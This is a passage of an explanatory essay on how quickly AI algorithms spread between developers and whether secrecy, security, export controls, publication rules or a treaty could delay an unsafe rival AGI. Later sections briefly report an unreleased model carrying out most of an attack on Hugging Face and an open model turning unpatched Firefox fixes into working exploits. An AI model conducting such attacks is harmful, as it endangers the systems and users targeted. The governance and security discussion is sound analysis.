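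He estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold in efficiency since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that cheaper hardware could have cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better learning algorithms by 5 and better use of the hardware by 2.5, which multiply to 600. These factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also admits that he has never trained a language model.

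One reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested only six of the field's more than 40 improvements. The reader also described a DeepMind model from 2021 that matched two open model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute, though DeepMind's paper contained no obvious explanation. Byrnes suspected that the reason was better data, since DeepMind had about 20 times as many books. If he is right, the company's main secret was its collection of books, which nobody could pass on in conversation.

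Byrnes uses this history to consider how the next approach might develop. If thousands of small improvements had made language models far more efficient, a newly discovered algorithm would probably also need years of refinement. He thinks researchers instead get close to the limit of an approach fairly quickly, so the core insight would be most of what there was to keep secret. He doesn't consider the comparison very strong evidence, and it leaves out some important changes. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, more than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured, but that step also made the models more expensive to run.

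### If the rival has no computers

In the earlier example, a leak in year 2 let the rival finish an unsafe AGI in year 2.5, half a year before the careful project made its own system safe. This timeline included only researchers' time.

Now suppose the rival also needs 18 months, another invented figure, to assemble enough compute for the training run. If it starts buying on the day of the leak, its researchers finish in year 2.5 but wait another year for the machines. It can't have an AGI before year 3.5, half a year after the careful project has made its own system safe, so the leak does no harm.

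| Rival's position after the leak in year 2 | Research left | Wait for compute | Earliest unsafe AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the computers | 6 months | None | Year 2.5 |
| Has to assemble them | 6 months | 18 months | Year 3.5 |
| Steals a method like the one Byrnes fears | About 2 months | None | About year 2.2 |

The last row divides 30 person-years, the top of Byrnes's range, among the rival's 200 researchers. Since they would need only a few ordinary chips, a shortage of compute would not delay them.

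In the second row, the leak becomes harmful again if the rival can cut its wait to less than a year. A leaked method might itself make that possible. If it reduces the compute needed for AGI to a tenth, a rival that already has a tenth of the amount originally needed can start at once. Stolen weights would be worse, because the rival would need only enough computers to run the finished model.

A rival may also have bought its computers before the leak, for another purpose. The large AI companies regularly buy computers to train and run their current models. The wait for compute therefore protects the careful project from newcomers, but not from its largest competitors.

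## How fast do key algorithms spread?

A large AI company with enough computers may need only a rival's method to catch up, so the rival's lead depends on how soon that method becomes known. In the best-documented cases, other developers matched or came close to a new result between four months and two years after its announcement. In the slowest cases, getting enough computers was a bigger obstacle than learning the method.

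### Papers

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study Ben Cottier carried out mainly in 2022, examines how long other developers took to match it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. The first open model about as good as GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta offered to researchers on request in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

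Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle for developers who wanted a model like GPT-3, followed by finding people who could train one. Data and algorithms held them back much less, because data was far cheaper and most of the algorithms were public. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta spent $6 million on OPT two years later, partly because chips had improved. He is 85% confident that no university, small company or state laboratory built a publicly known model of this kind by itself in those two years.

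The GPT-3 paper also published settings that, Cottier estimates, save someone copying such a model about 8% of the compute. EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, used them for a smaller model and probably saved a month. OpenAI did not release its training code, which delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks.

DeepMind and Google needed none of this help because they already had the engineers, data and computers. Cottier thinks they lacked evidence of how useful such a large model would be and how predictably language models improve with scale. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published that evidence, another developer would have taken about six months to discover it, with a range of one to 18 months. DeepMind had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, so the paper probably sped up that work rather than prompting it.

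These are one researcher's estimates from a handful of similar models, and many of them could be wrong by a large factor. They suggest that the proof that scaling worked was the most valuable part of the paper, at least for the strongest competitors. OpenAI could not have demonstrated GPT-3 without revealing much of that proof.

### The news that something works

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares the effect of a breakthrough on other laboratories to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

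One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein. DeepMind showed its results in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021, about seven months later. On the same day, a small academic team published a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which it had developed knowing the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or training details. Ho estimates from the published charts that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

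The university team could attempt RoseTTAFold because training it took only 64 chips for four weeks, about a seventieth of the minimum compute in Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model. A few good hints were enough for that team, but even the full GPT-3 paper was not enough for a university team to build a GPT-3-like model.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, is a better test of how fast algorithms spread between AI companies. OpenAI announced it on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training method. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a description of its method. Reasoning models from xAI and Anthropic followed in February. Ho has heard that Anthropic got the technique working within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. This is hearsay, but plausible for a company that had the staff and computers ready.

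Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared models on benchmarks typical of each period and found that R1 was at first about 12 points behind the model it followed. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek rediscovered OpenAI's method or found another that works about as well, but the difference hardly matters to a competitor.

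OpenAI kept o1 secret for longer before announcing it than the method stayed secret afterwards. Buck and Anders put the earlier period at ten months in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, because an early form of the project, known as Q*, existed by November 2023. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the technique. OpenAI was presumably still improving the model for part of that time, so secrecy doesn't explain the full ten months. But a company seems to gain more time by hiding a success entirely than by announcing it and hiding only the method.

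### What employees know

Employees can pass on what a paper leaves out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Cottier estimates that in 2022 a developer with about $10 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 with a team of roughly four people with a combined two years' experience of training large models. With only $2 million, the developer would have had no room for mistakes and would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. A more expert team can therefore replicate a model with less compute, because it wastes less on mistakes.

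Buck and Anders, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to measure the value of inside knowledge. They asked how far into the future an outside safety researcher would have to see to learn as much as they would by joining a leading AI company. Buck's answer is two and a half months, close to the median answer of the company staff he has asked. He and Anders consider algorithms and architecture the least important kind of inside knowledge. They put more weight on how companies make their models safe and on what unreleased models can do.

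This ranking is based on usefulness to people who want AI to go well. A trick that halves the cost of training would teach a safety researcher very little, but a rival company might pay a lot for it. Buck and Anders also doubt that the companies have many big algorithmic secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind the companies' own despite less compute and worse data.

Buck is also an unusually well-informed outsider. He hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and researchers have occasionally told him things that looked like important trade secrets. Someone with no ties to the industry would learn far more than two and a half months' worth by joining a company. For a large competitor with its own network of former colleagues, that estimate may be about right or even too high.

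Some secrets are also known to more people than their owners think. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws when DeepMind published them, so the paper was news to outsiders but gave those two competitors little new information.

Ho doubts that job changes help the weaker companies catch up. Researchers leave leading companies for smaller ones, but many also move the other way and bring their ideas with them. The leaders can also pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

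### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation passes on a model's abilities but not the method that produced them, and any competitor who can buy access to a model can try it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. At a guess of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens.

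Distillation can work with much less. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning skills on to several smaller models, whose scores show how much survived:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | Mathematics test (MATH) | Advanced science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
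| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model kept nearly all of R1's skill at mathematics but lost much of its ability in science. The smallest model scored little better on the science test than the 25% expected from guessing. Judging distillation by the mathematics scores alone would greatly overestimate how much ability it transfers.

Ho roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined. Distillation would therefore narrow the gap for a company in their position, but not close it. The company would still have to do much of its own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to match the leaders' reasoning across many kinds of task.

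He is even less impressed by the copying of methods. A company that understood a new method the day it was announced might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. The leader can also copy its followers, especially if they publish. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they can't just copy the leaders' tested recipes.

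Ho asks whether a company with much less compute can compete at the frontier, and he admits that his evidence is limited. But a careless developer could be dangerous even if it only reaches the same capabilities later. If the leader has an AGI and a rival stays six months behind, the rival will have one in six months. The leader's further progress in that time doesn't reduce the danger unless the leader can use its system to stop the rival.

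A project can prevent distillation by letting no outsider use its model, though it would give up the income from outside users. It can't keep the whole method from its staff, who need to know at least part of it to do their jobs.

### Theft

In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the data centres where the company trains its AI models. According to the indictment, he copied material from internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 500 files over about a year from May 2022, while secretly working with two technology companies in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

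Ding's job gave him access to the files, and Google discovered the copying only months after it had ended. This supports the view of the experts RAND consulted that almost any attacker could feasibly use an insider. But the files dealt with the infrastructure for training models, so the case does not show how quickly a stolen learning algorithm would spread. Nobody knows how much time the files would have saved a competitor.

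Cottier left theft and leaks out of his study because they did not seem to have contributed to the spread of models like GPT-3. At that time, competitors could find most of what they needed in papers. As companies publish less, a thief has more to gain. Successful thefts may also remain unknown, so the small number of court cases is a poor guide to how common thefts are.

### The lag of open-weight models

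A popular way to judge how fast AI spreads is to measure how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measures this with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and late May 2026. The recent gap is six months if an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one to count as having caught up.

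*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It got about as far in simulated attacks on a whole network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

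Later figures are in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) makes that estimate for GLM-5.2's successor. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on general benchmarks and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on the measure. Cloutier and colleagues think open developers take about half as long to match each new kind of model as they took to match the last. The updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, while open developers took about five to six months to match the first really useful agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer). That pattern is based on three periods and on benchmarks chosen partly by taste. Epoch AI's average gap, which covers every day rather than just the first model of each new kind, grew slightly.

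None of these figures measures how long an idea takes to spread. A developer may understand a new method at once and then spend months buying chips and training a model, so the idea spreads much faster than the lag suggests. Another developer may distil a leading model and match its scores without learning the method. Buck and Anders point out that open developers' algorithms may therefore be further behind than their models appear.

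The figures also start from the day a company releases a model, which may be long after training ends. Open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on machine learning tasks. But OpenAI had finished training the model 218 days before releasing it, so the lag from the end of training was more than a year and a half.

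Companies don't release every model, either. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not put on general release, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If nobody outside the company can test such a model, the index compares open models with a weaker one and understates the gap. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

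Even after a model is released, most individuals may not be able to run it. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. Few people have that hardware, though a large company or a government could easily get it.

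### How many months secrecy has bought

In these cases, the time before an announcement was sometimes as important as the time after it:

| Result | How long the developer kept it back | Time from announcement until others caught up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 4 months | 7 months at DeepMind, 23 months for an open model |
| AlphaFold 2 | Unknown | About 7 months, to a somewhat weaker program |
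| GPT-4 | About 7 months after training | More than a year for an open model |
| o1 | At least 10 months | 4 months to a somewhat weaker model, 8.5 months to an equal |

Secrecy accounts for only part of these delays. OpenAI tested GPT-4 and turned it into a product during those seven months, and most of the 23 months for GPT-3 came from the cost of compute. Cottier's estimate that hiding the GPT-3 results would have gained about six months isolates the effect of secrecy better, but it is a judgement about something that didn't happen. The 14 months for o1 consist of ten months of silence and four with an unpublished method. These cases suggest that secrecy about an important method has delayed well-equipped competitors by between a few months and a little over a year.

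The true figure could be higher, because the table includes only cases that ended with a public announcement and so omits any method a company is still keeping secret. It could also be lower for a method that many groups are already close to finding.

In the earlier example, a careful project reaches AGI in year 2 and needs a year to make it safe. Suppose its largest rival has enough computers and lacks only the method. If the project announces its success at once and the rival catches up in four months, as DeepSeek nearly did, the rival has an unsafe AGI eight months before the project is ready. If the project stays silent for ten months first, the rival reaches AGI after 14 months, two months after the project has finished its safety work. The same secrecy would not help if the safety work took five years.

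A few months can be more valuable against misuse. The AI Security Institute describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models, before criminals have equally good models without safeguards. But defenders have to use that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

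If AI systems made research five times as fast, a two-month lead would allow as much work as ten months do now. A project could get far more safety work done in a short lead if it used its AI systems for that work. Buck and Anders also expect the leading company to release and leak less at that stage, because it would feel less pressure from competitors. But a rival with similar systems could reconstruct a method much faster than DeepSeek did, so the lead might last only weeks.

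## Who could restrict the flow of AI research, and how

OpenAI could keep o1 secret for ten months because it had to control only its own staff. Conferences and governments would have to restrain people who don't work for them, which is much harder. In the United States, the Constitution also protects many of those people.

### A laboratory's own rules

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. The policy covers information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code or a new technique that trains networks faster. It also forbids staff to reveal that the company is interested in a known technique, because that could draw other people's attention to the technique.

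| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other laboratory | Everyone on the project agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

Anyone at Conjecture can ask for a new project to be kept secret, and the coordinator must justify any refusal. The first coordinator was Connor Leahy, the company's head, who three years earlier had planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 in defiance of OpenAI. Conjecture fires anyone who leaks secrets on purpose, regardless of seniority.

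The lists are short because each added person makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that everyone keeps it is 77% for five people and only 21% for 30.

Requiring everyone to agree before a project becomes less secret gives each member a veto, which has the drawback described earlier. It also makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it, even though widely known secrets are the most likely to leak. A coordinator who is slow to reply can also delay a project, because researchers need permission before consulting a colleague.

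Conjecture designed the policy to prevent careless leaks, not to stop spies, and largely left the coordinator and project leaders to judge which ideas were dangerous. It is hard to tell how well this worked, because a company may not notice when a secret gets out. The policy had little visible influence on larger companies. In their 2023 review, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues knew of no other major AGI laboratory that had disclosed anything similar.

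Under one proposal, laboratories would set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and require a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before each publication. Researchers would store withheld findings in a private archive that records the date. They could then lose less by keeping a finding secret, because they could later prove that they had been first.

### Secrecy for business reasons

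The large companies became more secretive without adopting such a system. In early 2023 Google decided that its researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had used the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's design, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, because AGI would be too powerful to give away.

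By February 2024, leading companies were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and telling some to stop publishing altogether, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). Companies had previously recruited academics by offering them the freedom to publish.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made publication even harder. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months (Investing.com, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025).

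Six months is a substantial delay in this field, and it is Cottier's estimate of how much time OpenAI would have gained by hiding its GPT-3 results. But DeepMind, as the scientists described its rules, chose which papers to hold back based on their commercial value. The company reportedly held back work that showed its own models performing poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). A reviewer concerned with safety would often want to publish such findings, at least once the developer had been able to fix the weakness. The same reviewer might hold back a dangerous idea with no commercial value, which a reviewer concerned only with profit would have no reason to stop.

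Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, adds that the model is expensive to run and that Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expected companies to keep more of their best models private for a mix of such reasons.

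A company's motive for keeping a method secret doesn't change how little outsiders learn while it stays secret, but it does affect when the company will release it. A company that hides a method to protect its profits will release it when doing so becomes more profitable, whether or not anyone has made the method safe.

Commercial secrecy also makes safety harder to check. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent, and that developers disclosed little about how they had trained them. РБК-Украина's *Контроль вместо безопасности* relays an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, though it says the evaluators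 choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI says it usually removes only confidential information. When it prepared the report on the Hugging Face incident, it also changed the structure, tone and emphasis, but the researchers said the report kept their main findings.

The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who works for several of them could carry a method from one to another. They propose to supervise evaluators and bar them from working for competing laboratories at the same time. These measures would protect secrets without giving a company any say over the findings. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations.

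In November 2026 the debate shifted to whether companies should release their newest models at all. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew of the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) relays their account that some employees want to restrict new models to internal use and others want the companies to stop training them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because an unreleased model carried out most of it.

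OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a different approach that month. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), he published figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and called for common limits across the industry. Companies that agree to slow down together have to show one another how far they have got. They can do that without explaining their methods, but seeing the figures alone may encourage a competitor to try harder.

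### Security against thieves

Publication rules do nothing to stop spies. RAND's study of model weights sets out five levels of security, which Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes roughly as follows:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals who attack at random |
| 2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs |
| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups without state backing |
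| 4 | Less capable states, or leading states with other priorities |
| 5 | A leading state determined to steal the weights |

Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed in February 2024 that most AI laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. Companies have had time to improve since then. He thought they might reach level 3 or even 4 for their own sake, but not level 5, which could cost about a third of an AI company's budget. RAND thought the research needed for level 5 might take five years. A company that paid for level 5 would fall behind competitors that didn't.

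A large AI project also gives a thief many ways in. Ladish and Heim point out in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each of whom needed a laptop and some access to the models. In 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group with no state backing, got into the chip company Nvidia by deceiving people and stole source code and the details of 71,000 employee accounts.

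The security levels were written for model weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded machines. A company that reached level 5 could still lose control of its best method if a researcher took a job elsewhere.

### Conferences and journals

Conferences have a little power over researchers who want recognition. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement on each paper's broader impact, including possible harm. It received more than 9,000 submissions that year, sent 13 to ethics reviewers, and rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist that asks researchers to consider harmful effects on society.

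In 2021 the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and charities, recommended that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work in every paper. It also recommended that laboratories review those consequences early in a project, when it is still easy to change course. It also asked conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers and to praise researchers who find problems in their own work.

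The early review is the most useful of these ideas, because a conference usually sees a paper too late to stop it from spreading. Researchers often post their papers online before or during review, and a rejection doesn't remove the copies. If a conference became strict, researchers could publish elsewhere. A conference also can't review a company's best methods if the company doesn't submit them. So a conference can influence what academics consider before they publish, but it can't keep an important algorithm secret.

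### Export controls

Governments can require a licence before anyone sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. Under American rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, so controls on AI algorithms could affect much of the industry's staff.

But those rules exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. Wasil and colleagues note that export control systems generally make such exceptions, and that a company could publish a technology to escape the controls. A developer might therefore need a licence to share a controlled method with one foreign partner but not to publish it. The Dutch government took the unusual step of testing the limits of such an exemption when it insisted that Fouchier's bird flu paper needed a licence.

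In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule didn't cover open-weight models or algorithms. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

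The new rule focuses on computers. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they have been able to rent them in other countries. To close this route, the Commerce Department now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries (BIS, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

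The rule doesn't stop anyone from learning an algorithm, and it would do nothing about a careless American company. It could still delay a rival that knows the method but lacks the machines, as in the earlier example where a company needed 18 months to assemble its compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to advanced AI chips may also fail in court. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore doubts that the bureau has the authority for every part of the rule.

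Companies have also taken steps against distillation themselves. iPress.ua reports that by April 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing information on how to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. They have an obvious commercial reason to cooperate on this, but much less reason to share information about their safety problems.

A government could go much further by running the only AGI project itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president direct so much computing power to one project that no other could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about this. The project could classify its results and use the state's own security services. To keep it cautious, she proposes that Congress give staff a protected way to report dangers and create a board of technical experts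 that could refuse a training run. These measures partly answer Yudkowsky's fear that a project under state protection would lose trustworthy command, although a government in a hurry might still appoint a board that agreed with it.

### The limits on censorship

American courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, because the government had not shown sufficient reason.

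Nuclear weapons are the main exception that Congress has tried to make. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about them is "born secret", meaning the law treats it as classified from the start, without any official decision. In March 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews.

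Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction. He accepted that the article wasn't a set of building instructions, but he thought it might help another country develop the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly delaying one article would do less harm than wrongly letting the magazine publish it, which might contribute to a nuclear war.

That reasoning would apply equally well to an algorithm for uncontrollable AGI, if officials could prove the danger. But the injunction only delayed publication. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional. Congress has passed no law that makes AI research born secret, so a judge today would have less legal authority to rely on than Warren did.

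The best-known case on computer code, however, went against the government. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him in 1993 that he would need an arms export licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal court held that source code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, mainly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no quick way to challenge them.

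The precedent is weaker than people often suppose, because the appeals court withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also found that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left room for the government to regulate what code does.

A paper or a short program that explains a new learning algorithm would probably get strong protection under this reasoning. Model weights might get less, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea. None of these cases settles that question.

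The government has more freedom to regulate what people do than what they say. It could limit the size of training runs without censoring papers, just as it stopped funding some virus experiments without forbidding journals to describe them. It can also enforce agreements to submit writing for review before publication, as the Supreme Court did in 1980 against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer. A state AGI project could require its staff to sign a similar agreement, but independent researchers who hadn't signed one could still publish.

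### A treaty on research

National rules don't bind foreign laboratories. In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence worldwide. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Countries would move most advanced AI chips to registered sites, where inspectors could check their use.

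A limit on compute would weaken over time if researchers kept finding better algorithms. The estimates in Gundlach's and Epoch AI's studies imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8 each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run 9 to 22 times that size does today. The gain might be smaller, since some of the largest past improvements help mainly at scales the treaty would forbid. But a single algorithm like the one Byrnes expects could make the limit useless.

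The draft therefore also restricts research. An international technical body would identify work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would classify it as controlled or banned. More efficient training methods could bring superintelligence closer. A method for spreading a training run over many small sites would make the treaty harder to verify, because inspectors would struggle to find the sites. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and prohibit banned research.

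Inspectors can't monitor what people are thinking about the way they can count chips, so the draft relies on several partial methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience work, and place auditors in organisations that could easily start forbidden projects. Whistleblowers would get protection, and countries could use their own intelligence services.

These methods might catch a company with hundreds of staff but would probably miss a few people testing ideas on ordinary computers, which is how Byrnes expects the discovery to be made. The treaty could still delay such people without any inspector finding them, because it would make it harder for them to test an idea in a large model and would deprive them of colleagues, conferences and careers.

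These restrictions would greatly reduce academic freedom. A government that tracks where scientists work could also use the information against its critics, and researchers in neighbouring fields might avoid legal subjects for fear of being investigated. In the United States, a treaty can't override the First Amendment, so Congress could implement the limits on experiments more easily than a ban on publishing theory.

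The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers limited encouragement. Wasil and colleagues explain that countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with nuclear energy in return. The bargain depended on distinguishing peaceful from harmful technology, and on the two leading powers' shared interest in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. That distinction is harder to make in AI research, since one training method can improve both a medical assistant and a dangerous system. The leading powers would also have to restrict themselves, which they largely avoided in the nuclear case. MIRI's team acknowledges that the political will for its proposed AI treaty doesn't exist yet.

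### The physicists' silence

Scientists have tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret before. In early 1939, soon after German chemists reported that uranium atoms could split, physicists wanted to know whether each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms. If so, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. On 2 February, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that they might have to withhold such results from Nazi Germany.

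Joliot's team published its first evidence of the extra neutrons in *Nature* in March. Szilard and his friends then proposed that American, British and French physicists stop publishing such results. Several agreed, but Joliot refused, partly because some American results had already come out. In April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but suggested that a chain reaction could work. By the end of the month, two groups of German physicists had told their government about the possible uses of uranium. Without an agreement, Szilard and Enrico Fermi published their results too.

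One refusal was enough to end the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Joliot wasn't reckless, since he had little assurance that none of his competitors would publish first.

The second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi's group at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the result, and Fermi reluctantly did so. Other papers still got out, including a June 1940 report on the discovery of neptunium, which decays into the bomb material plutonium. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to which American journals sent sensitive papers. The journals could hold a paper until after the war and print the original date of receipt, so its authors kept credit for being first. The dated archive that Wasil and colleagues want for AI would serve the same purpose.

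In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project instead relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. If Fermi's figure had been public, German physicists would have had reason to suspect their graphite. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because some German scientists recognised the problem of impurities, and the army may have rejected purer graphite because of its cost. Germany also put far less money into its project than the United States did.

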